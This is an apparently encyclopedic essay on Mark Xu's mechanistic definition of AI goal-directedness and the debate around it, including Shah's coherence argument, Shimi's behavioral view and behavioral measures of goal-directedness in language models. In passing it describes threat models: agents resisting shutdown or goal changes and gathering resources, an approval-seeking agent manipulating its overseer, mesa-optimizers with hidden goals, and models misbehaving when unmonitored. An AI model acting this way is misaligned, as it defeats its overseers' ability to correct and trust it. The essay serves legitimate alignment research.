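# Mark Xu's Mechanistic Definition of Goal-Directedness

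## The debate over what makes a system goal-directed

Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) proposes defining a system as goal-directed if its internal structure separates into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. Xu also conjectured that systems that behave as if they had goals will turn out to contain both. He did the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. He posted it on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing research on how to make AI systems do what people intend.

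Xu noted that most earlier discussion had taken a behavioral view, in which a system has a goal if mentioning the goal helps an observer predict what the system will do. He called his alternative mechanistic. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) still sorts definitions into behavioral and mechanistic ones.

The definition matters because common arguments for danger from advanced AI assume that it will pursue goals. An early example is Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal from being altered and gathers resources. Researchers call these aims convergent instrumental subgoals, and a powerful system that pursued them could come into conflict with people even if its final goal sounded harmless. But Omohundro defined artificial intelligence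 as having goals, so his conclusion covers only systems that have them. Thorstad (2026) disputes the step from goals to power-seeking, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that no leading defense establishes it in a form strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. The debate that Xu joined is about an earlier step, whether an intelligent system must have goals at all.

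### Shah's argument from coherence

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, took up that step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He disputed the claim that intelligence alone is enough to infer goals. People might also expect advanced AI to have goals because its builders will want it to, but Shah left that reason for a separate essay.

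A policy is a rule that determines which action a system takes after any given history of observations and actions. A utility function assigns each outcome or history a number for how much the agent prefers it. An agent maximizes expected utility if, for each available action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total.

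Coherence arguments hold that if an agent does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's and is certain to do better in at least one situation. The usual example is someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, this person pays a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, and ends up with A again and three pennies fewer.

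The argument for danger builds on this. If humans could spot such a failure in a superintelligent agent, so could the agent, so it will look coherent to us. That means we should model it as an expected utility maximizer. Expected utility maximizers are dangerous, and therefore so is the agent. Shah accepted that the agent would look like a maximizer and denied that anything alarming follows, because every possible agent looks like one. Take any policy at all and define

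U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over T steps the policy earns T points, one for each action. A policy that departs from it k times earns T − k. The original policy therefore maximizes U, and nothing in the reasoning depended on which policy it was. (The construction needs a repair if an agent's actions can end the run early, since one departure could then buy many extra steps and extra points. It is enough to pay nothing for any step after the first departure.)

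Shah's main example was a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it can jerk left, jerk right or stay still, and that a list of random numbers drives its motors. In the first three seconds it jerks left, left and right. The utility function U gives one point for jerking left at the start, one for jerking left after that, and one for jerking right after two jerks to the left. The robot earns three points, the maximum, and would have earned only two if it had stayed still in the third second. If the motor burns out in the fourth second, a utility function of the same kind can give the highest score to the history that includes the burnout. So the robot can maximize utility without having any reason to guard its power supply or do anything else on Omohundro's list. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect itself, since a breakdown would prevent future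 twitches.

Shah gave two more examples, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A and one that follows a randomly generated policy. Neither seems to aim at anything, and nobody can drain money from either, because it is hard to say what they would prefer to keep.

The best-known coherence result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, is mathematically sound. It shows how an agent with consistent preferences should choose between gambles, but it does not restrict what those preferences are about. If they are about whole histories of the universe, behavior can never reveal a circular preference, because no history comes up for choice twice. The theorem constrains behavior more when preferences are about the state of the world at a single time, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would take that form.

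Shah argued that a twitching robot could be intelligent, because it might contain a component that predicts the future very accurately but has no influence on the motors. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but the argument he was attacking was supposed to hold without any assumptions about what people would build.

He also made an exception, which is the part of his essay most relevant to Xu. If an agent maximizes the expectation of an *explicitly represented* utility function, Shah expected goal-driven behavior "most of the time". Such a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the agent, and simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce behavior aimed at a goal. A function that counts paperclips, for example, takes a few lines. The U of a patternless policy is not simple, since a full table of it needs about 1.7 billion histories even with only three possible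 movements and twenty steps.

Simplicity cannot be the only criterion, because the letter-A agent's utility function is also short, and Shah's "most of the time" allows for this. Still, the exception makes the system's internal workings relevant. Two systems can have exactly the same policy even if one computes its actions from a stored utility function and the other looks them up in a table, so whether a system explicitly represents a utility function cannot be determined from its actions alone.

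### Replies to Shah

Ronny Fernandez accepted the logic but thought it addressed the wrong question. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he argued that we should ask whether "expected utility maximizer" is the *best* description of a system, since it is always a possible one. Two programs could predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the entire world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest under a utility function made to fit. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot is not goal-directed. For a chess program, the goal-based description is better. Anyone could in principle compute the program's next move by hand from the source code, but it takes far less work to ask what a player who wanted to win would do.

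Fernandez's test deals with the twitching robot, but how easy a system is to predict depends on who is predicting. Shah replied that many people without technical training have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. Program length depends less on the predictor, since changing the programming language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed amount, but finding the shortest program for a real system is rarely practical. Another commenter pointed out that applying the test to a proposed AI design requires either working out how the system would behave, in which case one can check directly for deception, or examining its architecture, in which case modeling it as a utility maximizer may be unnecessary.

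Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Shah sixteen days after Xu's post appeared. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) conceded that coherence rules out no behavior but argued that it can still make some behaviors more likely than others. She reasoned that coherence depends on how an agent's actions fit its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an outsider can invent a utility function that makes the actions look coherent. She described an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for no more than $5 would have bought. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence, but if it prefers its owner to have money and weighs its preferences inconsistently, both the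 program and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace guessed that such changes usually make a system more effective at pursuing something and rarely turn it into a twitching robot. She did not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she noted that humans are still reliably incoherent in some well-known choices between gambles.

In the comments on Grace's post, Shah said she had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He denied that one can infer from an agent's intelligence that it cares about anything. He did not dispute that an agent that already cares about things does better by caring about them consistently. Grace then distinguished having goals weakly, meaning having some drive toward something at least sometimes, from having them strongly, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones, but both agreed that it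 does not create the weak goals. Grace wrote up the position in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah approved the summary.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, used the term "behavioral expected utility maximization" for the view Shah had criticized, in which the utility function is defined purely from what the agent does. He judged it inadequate as a theory of goal-directedness because it applies to any agent. Grace's appeal to internal preferences offered a way to avoid this problem, but her footnote explained an internal preference as a tendency to produce certain actions, which again refers to behavior. Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters. One could prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection to real health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health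 points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a working system of health points would greatly help in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but maintained that it would not help anyone design a liver. An account of goals that can guide the design of a mind would have to refer to the parts of the mind, and Ngo thought nobody had such an account.

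The dispute over Shah's essay was still going in 2026, when a critic argued in its comments that training would eliminate the strange preferences over histories on which Shah's counterexamples depend. Reinforcement learning rewards a system according to the results of its actions and strengthens whatever led to reward. According to the critic, policies that run in circles and waste energy would score badly in almost any such environment. The reply was that the argument for danger has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and the second is that a highly competent agent to which outcomes matter will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals. Training on outcomes may well be a good reason to believe the first part, but it is a premise about how people build AI that is not in the coherence theorems.

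The reply is right about the logic. It also makes Shah's result matter less in practice than it seemed to in 2018, since developers now train their strongest models partly by rewarding results. Well before the exchange, Shah himself had come to think that deep reinforcement learning, in which the learner is a large neural network, was likely but not certain to produce strongly goal-directed systems.

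### The intentional stance and the five properties

Fernandez's proposal resembles an earlier idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's parts. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it works as designed, as when a person sets an alarm clock and expects it to ring without knowing how its circuits work. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. Someone who takes this stance toward the Go program AlphaGo can confidently predict that it will win, but cannot predict its next move.

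Dennett applied the intentional stance even to thermostats, and anything can be described that way, just as anything maximizes some utility function. He considered the stance justified only where it predicts behavior more accurately or with less effort than the alternatives. He also held that any system the stance predicts well really has beliefs, whatever its internal workings. Extended to goals, this view gives a purely behavioral definition, roughly the one Xu started from.

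Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the comparison into a calculation in their 2018 paper *Agents and Devices*. They computed the probability that an object's path through a small simulated world came from a "device", a mechanical rule that maps histories to actions, or from an "agent" that learns and seeks reward, giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Running in circles came out as device-like, heading straight for a particular zone came out as agent-like, and other paths fell in between. These results match intuition, but they cover only toy worlds where the researchers could write down both kinds of explanation in full.

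By January 2021, there were enough rival ideas for Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman to publish a literature review on the Alignment Forum. They collected the intuitions that recur in writing about goals, without endorsing all of them, and turned them into tests of five properties that any future definition should pass. They did not offer a definition of their own.

A definition must restrict the space of possible goals because, as Shah argues, if every utility function counts as a goal, then everything has one. It might admit only simple utility functions or, as Ngo suggests, state goals in terms of concepts the system itself has. The idea of explainability comes from Dennett. People speak of goals because doing so helps them predict a system's behavior, so the advantage of a goal-based explanation over a mechanical one should grow as a system becomes more goal-directed.

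Generalization has its roots in psychology, which has long contrasted goal-directed behavior with habit. Habits are quick and take little effort, but they are inflexible. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food it delivers has lost its appeal is acting from habit, while a rat that stops was pressing the lever to get the food. A system that pursues a goal should likewise adapt when its surroundings change. Far-sightedness, by contrast, hardly appears outside the literature on AI risk, where almost every source mentions it. The dangers described there include gathering resources and deceiving an overseer, which have immediate drawbacks and later benefits, so only a system that considers distant consequences has much reason to do either.

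The last property is efficiency, which the reviewers distinguished from success. A person trying to beat AlphaGo will almost certainly lose, but their behavior is still goal-directed, so goal-directedness can't depend on reaching the goal. The more goal-directed a system is, the better it should use the means it has.

An observer could check for most of these five properties without examining the system's internals. Shimi later argued that goal-directedness is a matter of behavior, whereas Xu adapted the same properties to describe internal structure.

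Xu's interest in structure fits the problem his mentor, Hubinger, was working on. In 2019 Hubinger and four colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, possibly for a goal other than the one it was trained on. They argued that training tends to favor simple models, and that a compact search procedure can be simpler than a long list of separate responses. Inner alignment is the problem of making such a model's goal match its training objective. Suppose developers train a model to reach the exit of a maze, and the exit is green in every training maze. A model that seeks exits and a model that seeks green things would behave identically throughout training, and a description that mentions either goal would predict both equally well. Developers could tell the two models apart only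 by testing them in a maze where the exit and a green object are in different places, or by finding a way to read the goal from the model's internals beforehand.

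## Xu's definition: a goal and a process that pursues it

Xu opened *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* with an analogy from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between states, and then accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In a nondeterministic one (NFA), they can lead to several next states or to none, and the machine accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. Every NFA has an equivalent DFA, which accepts the same strings but may need far more states.

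In *DFA can be exponentially larger than equivalent NFA*, Malkin (2018) proved how large the difference can get. An NFA with 11 states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. It can stay in its start state whatever it reads, but when it reads a 1 it can also move to the first of a chain of ten other states. Each later symbol moves it one state along the chain. The last state is the accepting state and has no exit, so a path succeeds only if it left the start state by reading the tenth symbol from the end.

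A DFA cannot follow several paths at once, and which symbol is tenth from the end isn't determined until the string stops. The DFA therefore needs a separate state for every possible run of ten symbols, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With fewer states, two different runs would leave the machine in the same state. If they differ in their fourth symbol, adding three zeros to both makes that symbol tenth from the end, so the machine should accept one string and reject the other. But it was in the same state before the zeros, so it accepts both or rejects both.

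Xu used the two kinds of machine to separate two meanings of "this machine is an NFA". In the behavioral sense, a machine is an NFA to the extent that its inputs and outputs are simpler to describe as those of an NFA than as those of a DFA. In the mechanistic sense, it is an NFA if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. A computer that works through a table with 1,024 rows, one for each state of the DFA, is mechanistically a DFA but behaviorally an NFA, because an NFA with only 11 states can describe which inputs it accepts.

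Adam Shimi, who co-wrote the literature review that Xu drew on, objected in a comment that he did not see how anyone could build a nondeterministic mechanism. A real machine either has one next step or picks among several at random, and an NFA does neither. *Pipelined Parallel Finite Automata Evaluation* (Sateesh, Mckeon and colleagues, 2019) describes a circuit that simulates an NFA by keeping one bit for each state and switching on the bits for all the states the NFA could currently be in. The paper's example accepts strings of a's and b's whose third letter from the end is an a, which takes four states as an NFA and eight as a DFA. Micron's Automata Processor, the subject of Roy, Srivastava and Aluru's *Programming Techniques for the Automata Processor*, runs many NFAs in hardware at once. Shimi is right that such a circuit is deterministic, since nothing in it chooses a path. But its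 parts match the NFA's states one for one, unlike the rows of the DFA's eight-row table.

The match is less decisive than it looks, because the DFA can also be found in the four-state circuit. The bit for the start state is always on, and the other three record whether each of the last three letters was an a. Those three bits have eight possible patterns, which are the eight states of the DFA. An engineer who counts single bits as states will therefore find an NFA, while one who counts patterns of bits will find a DFA. Xu is still right that what a machine accepts does not determine how it works inside. But inspecting the inside doesn't show what kind of machine it is until someone decides which physical features count as its parts, and anyone looking for a goal inside a program has to make the same decision.

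### The definition and its four conditions

Xu offered a rough definition that requires an agent to divide into two parts, a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. Optimization here means searching through options and selecting those that score well by some standard. A traditional chess program fits the definition easily because one part of the code scores positions and another searches for the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the same search code will play to lose. Xu also compared the distinction between behavioral and mechanistic definitions to honesty, since a person can be honest behaviorally, by usually telling the truth, or mechanistically, by caring about telling it.

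Xu adapted four of the five properties in the literature review to this definition. The goal should be relatively compact, meaning that the part of the mechanism that makes up the goal should be small. This replaces the rule that not everything may count as a goal. For the behavioral version, Xu had wanted "a low-entropy distribution over possible goals". Shimi could not make sense of this phrase and asked whether it meant the prior probabilities of an observer who infers goals from behavior. The mechanistic version avoids that question because it concerns the size of a component, not a probability distribution.

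Calling a system goal-directed should also help explain and predict its internal mechanisms. Someone who knows that a chess program consists of a goal and a search can guess that it has a scoring routine, that the search uses this routine many times per move, and that altering the routine will change what the program plays for without making it worse at looking ahead. If those guesses are wrong, the description is a poor account of the mechanism, no matter how well it predicts the program's moves.

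The generalization condition requires the optimization process to be able to achieve its goal in a broad range of environments. A navigation program that plans a route on any map meets this condition, but one that stores the best routes for one town does not, even if the two give identical directions there.

Xu's last condition is that as a system becomes more goal-directed in the mechanistic sense, it should pursue its goal more efficiently. Shimi asked whether this was backwards. As worded, it is a prediction about goal-directed systems, but a definition would need to infer goal-directedness from efficiency. Neither direction fits well with a definition based on structure. A chess program that examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth separates perfectly into goal and search, yet it wastes most of its effort. A neural network that picks a strong move without any search may use its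 computing time much more efficiently and have no separable goal.

Shimi liked the definition but did not think it described a rival kind of goal-directedness. In his view, mechanistically goal-directed systems are behaviorally goal-directed systems that have reached a certain level of competence. At that level, an observer can model the optimization directly and make better predictions than by using the intentional stance.

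### Why Xu left out far-sightedness

Xu dropped one property, far-sightedness. He considered far-sighted agents more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, and wrote that the mechanistic difference between them can be "as small as a single discount parameter".

A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. An agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ. The weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Suppose an agent can have 10 points now or 100 points in 30 steps. When γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth about 4 points, so the agent takes the 10. When γ is 0.99, it is worth about 74, so the agent waits. In both cases the agent's goal is points, and it chooses by the same method.

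The effect can reverse as the discount factor rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example in which one path yields 10 points at once, and the other yields 50 a step later and then takes 50 away. An agent with a factor of 0.2 takes the 10. At 0.5 it chooses the 50, because the later loss is discounted enough to leave a net value above 10. At 0.9 the loss nearly cancels the gain, so the agent takes the 10 again.

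Planners with different structures can behave the same at some discount factors. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that pursues only reward with one that also values information. On two tasks where an agent has to make several observations before it can act well, the planners behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, the planner that values information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other.

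Xu's claim is right about a program that can already predict far ahead. Raising the discount factor does little for a planner whose model of the world becomes inaccurate after ten steps, or whose search stops there. The claim also applies poorly to many trained networks, because the discount factor is often a setting of the training procedure, and two networks trained with different factors may differ in every weight.

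Unlike Xu, Shimi expected any mechanistically goal-directed system to be somewhat far-sighted. He regarded far-sightedness as a property of internal structure more than of behavior. Both think the difference lies inside the system, but Xu's definition allows something that looks only one step ahead to have a goal.

It is also unclear whether the discount factor belongs to the goal or to the process. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid and judged them by the undiscounted total. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and about 32 when they were more spread out. In that experiment the discount factor is part of the process, and the researchers tune it to serve the goal better. But if an agent really cares less about next year than about today, the discount factor is part of its goal.

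### What a goal can be about

Xu drew the definition as two branches, an explicitly represented goal and an explicit process that optimizes it. He wanted to know what type of thing the goal is defined over, how abstract its concepts are, and how complicated it is. He also wanted to know how much optimization power the process exerts and how much that power varies across environments.

Xu and Hubinger took up the question of type in a follow-up post, *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021). They assumed a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment, with a repeating cycle between the two. The agent observes the environment's state, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can be over environment states, observations, internal states or actions. A paperclip maximizer scores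 states of the environment by how many paperclips they contain. An agent that wants only to be happy scores its own internal states. A game-playing agent that values seeing a high score has a goal over observations, and would be as satisfied with a faked display as with a real win. A "twitch-bot" has a goal over actions, with one point for twitching now and nothing for anything else.

The post treats the discount factor as part of the goal. An agent's utility function depends on time, so a reward R at step t has utility Rγᵗ. An agent is completely short-sighted if its utility function gives no value to anything after the present step, and far-sighted if the function barely changes from step to step. On this account, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the agent's goal.

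Behavior usually doesn't show which type of goal a system has. Xu and Hubinger imagined Alice, who cares about the state of the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. An Alice who cares only about her observations would behave the same way if she intensely disliked the observation of entering the simulation. The second description is more complicated, which is a reason to prefer the first. Simplicity can't be used to choose between a thermostat having a goal over temperature readings and having one over internal states, because each reading corresponds to exactly one internal state and the two descriptions are equally simple.

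The type of goal matters because agents with different types can be dangerous in different ways. In another example from *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger compared two agents. The first picks actions for the approval they will bring, so it has a reason to manipulate its overseer, perhaps by persuading the overseer that the agent is conscious and deserves reward. The second has a goal over its own decision rule, and adopts the rule that the overseer would approve of most. An overseer would not approve of an openly manipulative rule, so this agent has no direct reason to manipulate, though it might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

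A system's goal can also be hard to identify because it can be described at different levels of abstraction. In the main example of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a mouse runs through a maze toward some cheese. Its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each of these has more specific versions, such as eating the cheese now rather than later. The paper argues that mechanistic accounts share this problem with behavioral ones. Someone who found a part of the mouse's brain that represents "cheese" would still have to work out how specific the representation is, for instance by checking whether it responds to other food.

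### A stored policy as a test case

Shah's construction can serve as a test of Xu's definition, though Xu did not use it that way. In the construction, U(h, a) is 1 for the action that a given policy takes after history h and 0 for every other action. A program could store U as a table, with a row for each history and a score for each action. At every step, it would find the row for the history so far, compare the scores and take the action that scores 1.

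This program separates into a goal (the table) and an optimization process (the comparison). It works in a broad range of environments, since the policy covers any history and the program gets the maximum score wherever it runs. It is also perfectly efficient, because no other program could score higher. The goal-based description correctly predicts the program's internals, because its memory contains scores and its code picks the highest one. The program fails only one of Xu's four conditions, compactness, because its goal is too large. The table contains as much information as the whole policy, while the comparison takes a line or two of code.

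Far-sightedness would also have excluded this program, since it never considers what an action will lead to. Without that property, only compactness can exclude such programs, and it can't exclude all of them. For example, Shah describes an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. A short rule, with no table, can give 1 to that action and 0 to the rest, and a program that maximizes this score meets all four conditions. Xu could accept this result, since the follow-up post treats twitch-bot as an agent with a goal over actions. But then having a goal in Xu's sense doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to protect itself or gather resources.

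Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already studied this kind of split in a different setting. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), they asked whether an observer who knows a person's policy completely can work out what the person wants. They represented the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the person if p(R) equals the observed policy. One pair that always fits combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does. This pair is the stored-policy program again. Another combines a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the observed policy with a reward of zero for everything.

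Armstrong and Mindermann argued that these artificial pairs are among the simplest that fit, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. The policy can be computed from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The artificial pairs come close to that limit because they add only a few lines to the policy. A description of a person's real aims and biases contains extra information, so it will usually be longer.

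Their result concerns inference from behavior, whereas Xu's definition allows a researcher to look inside the system, where a stored table is easy to tell from a search. The result still limits what "compact" can mean. A short total description is not enough, since the artificial pairs have one. A small goal is not enough either, because the planner that ignores its reward has the smallest possible goal, a constant zero. Xu's explainability condition excludes that planner because the supposed goal plays no part in how the planner works.

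It might be better to compare the goal's length with the size of the policy it produces, but the result depends on how one measures the policy. The letter-A rule counts as compact if the policy's size is the number of rows in a full table, but not if it is the length of the shortest program for the policy, because the rule is about as long as that program. The goal in a chess program counts as compact on both measures, because "checkmate the opponent" is much shorter than any program that plays well. The shortest-program measure therefore gives more sensible results, though it is as hard to apply here as in Fernandez's test.

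### Undefined terms and the intended use

Xu did not define "compact" in his post or choose a way to measure it, and the follow-up did not define it either. In a footnote, Xu and Hubinger wrote that some notion of complexity probably makes certain descriptions of an agent simpler than others, but that they did not yet know what that notion was.

Xu did not define "optimization power" either. It could mean the number of options that a process examines, or how unlikely a random choice would be to do as well. Suppose two chess programs play equally well, but one examines a million positions per move and the other examines a hundred well-chosen ones. The first program has more optimization power by the first measure, but the two are equal by the second. Xu also gave no standard for how broad a range of environments must be, what makes a concept abstract, or when two parts of a mechanism count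 as separate.

Some of this vagueness matters less given Xu's purpose for the definition. He thought that mechanistic strategies for inner alignment, such as relaxed adversarial training, would need an account of goals inside a system. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. But they cannot always construct the inputs that matter, such as convincing evidence that nobody is monitoring the model any longer. In the relaxed version, they look for descriptions of such situations, use the model's internals to estimate whether it would misbehave in them, and penalize it if so. This is easier if the model contains a goal that they can locate.

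The follow-up post explains why rewarding good behavior might not be enough. If developers reward an agent for adopting a decision rule that earns high approval, the agent would earn the same reward by creating situations in which its actions earn high approval. Many kinds of agent would score equally well, and which kind emerges depends on what the training method favors. Xu and Hubinger suggested rewarding an agent for what it values as well as for what it does, which would require tools for reading a goal from a trained network.

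## Should goals be defined by what is inside a system?

In 2020, before Xu's post, Shimi argued that goal-directedness must be defined by a system's behavior alone, not its internal structure. He reasoned that researchers want to know whether a system is goal-directed because that should help them predict how safe it will be and how well it will compete with other systems, both of which depend only on what the system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything more, two systems that always acted alike could differ in goal-directedness despite being equally safe and competitive, which would make the concept a worse predictor of both.

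He used "behavior" to mean everything a system would do in every possible environment. Nobody can observe that much, so he expected researchers to use source code and other internal evidence to work out how goal-directed a system is. But the definition itself would not refer to the internals, so a machine that ran on a giant lookup table would be exactly as goal-directed as one with a little person inside who made the same choices.

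The last step of this argument fails if goal-directedness causes behavior, as a commenter, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth, pointed out. By analogy, suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has an infection in order to predict what a thermometer will read. The reading depends only on the patient's temperature, but that doesn't mean having an infection is the same as having a certain temperature. Two patients can have the same high temperature, one because of an infection and the other because of heatstroke.

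The same reply rejected Shimi's stated assumption that different degrees of goal-directedness go with different degrees of safety. An AI system without any goal might be as dangerous as one with a harmful goal if, like nuclear weapons, it could make large, irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop it.

None of this shows that the behavioral definition is wrong, and the critic remained open to it. Shimi accepted nearly all of the criticism and admitted that he had no conclusive argument, but he still wanted any two systems with the same behavior to count as equally goal-directed. Another commenter doubted that two systems could behave the same but work differently inside, except in thought experiments, since generally intelligent systems could hardly act alike everywhere unless they also thought alike. The commenter gave the example of AlphaGo, which searches through possible games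 and picks moves that do well in many of them. AlphaGo contains a network that judges positions, and this network plays good Go without any search. An observer would struggle to tell from their moves which one is searching, but someone who knows which one is can better predict how each will play in unfamiliar positions.

### What still divides Shimi and Xu

In August 2021, five months after Xu's post, Shimi restated his view in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. He wrote that people who discuss goal-directedness really care about a range of behaviors, some of them dangerous, and that nobody yet knows exactly which behaviors it includes. He argued that even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce certain behaviors, so a clearer account of those behaviors would help everyone. He also stressed that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably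 requires knowing its structure, because there may be no other practical way to find out what it will do. He would give up the approach if the range of behaviors proved impossible to describe formally.

A commenter asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could temporarily imitate any behavior it is physically capable of. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act toward its goal to achieve it. That is true, but a developer needs to know about the goal before the system acts on it.

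Shimi and Xu would both look inside a system, but for different things. Shimi treats the internals as evidence about future behavior, so he would use any feature that helps predict it. Xu wants to know whether the system contains a goal and a process that pursues it. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, he compared a maze-solver that uses good rules of thumb with one that searches path by path, and said that the two could behave identically. Shimi objected that they might do so in every maze the developers tried, but would behave differently in other mazes. If Shimi is right, a definition based on complete behavior can also be used to distinguish the solvers, and the two views differ only on cases such as the stored policy, where a table and a reasoning program give the same answer in every possible situation.

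The disagreement still affects what researchers should look for. If a system's dangerous behavior comes from a thousand separate habits, the system may have no part that Xu would call a goal, but Shimi could count it as goal-directed.

### Two behavioral measures

Since 2021, researchers have developed numerical measures based on the behavioral view. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues start from Dennett's intentional stance and measure how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a row with cheese at one end walks toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. For every level of success that a cheese-seeker could have, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it, so that the hypothesis assumes nothing except how competent the mouse is. It then selects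 the policy that best predicts the mouse, which here also heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure treats reliable avoidance as equally strong evidence of purpose.

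MacDermott and colleagues address Shah's construction by letting the observer score a system only on things other than its own actions, such as states of the world. If the goal could be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, including the twitching robot's. They proved that a system always scores zero for anything it can't affect. They also found that a policy's score for a goal falls as the goal becomes easier. When they enlarged the target area in a small grid world, more policies did well, so doing well was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for the target.

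But the score depends on what the observer thinks to measure, so a system strongly directed at something else can get a misleadingly low score. The score also covers only the situations a system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged that mechanistic methods might do better on both points, but they judged in 2024 that the study of networks' internals was still too immature and that behavioral methods were more practical for now.

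*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, describes a case that an internal definition handles better. The mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so every route is equally good. An observer who looks only at success can't distinguish a mouse hunting for cheese from one wandering at random, and both score zero. On Xu's definition, the hunting mouse still has its goal, because the goal is part of the mouse and doesn't depend on cheese being in the maze.

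Low scores can also reflect a lack of skill, a problem that Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to solve. They wanted to know how fully a model uses the abilities it has, and defined its score as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. The researchers first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, then use its errors to simulate the towers it could build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16. Its score is (16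 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by fully using the ability it has. The literature review had recommended something like this when it distinguished efficiency from success.

Everitt and colleagues, including Rohin Shah, tested eight models in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed in the tasks that required measuring, although the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. These models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores matter less than the method. The models came out in roughly the same order on all four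 tasks, which bears on the definition because it suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model and not just the task.

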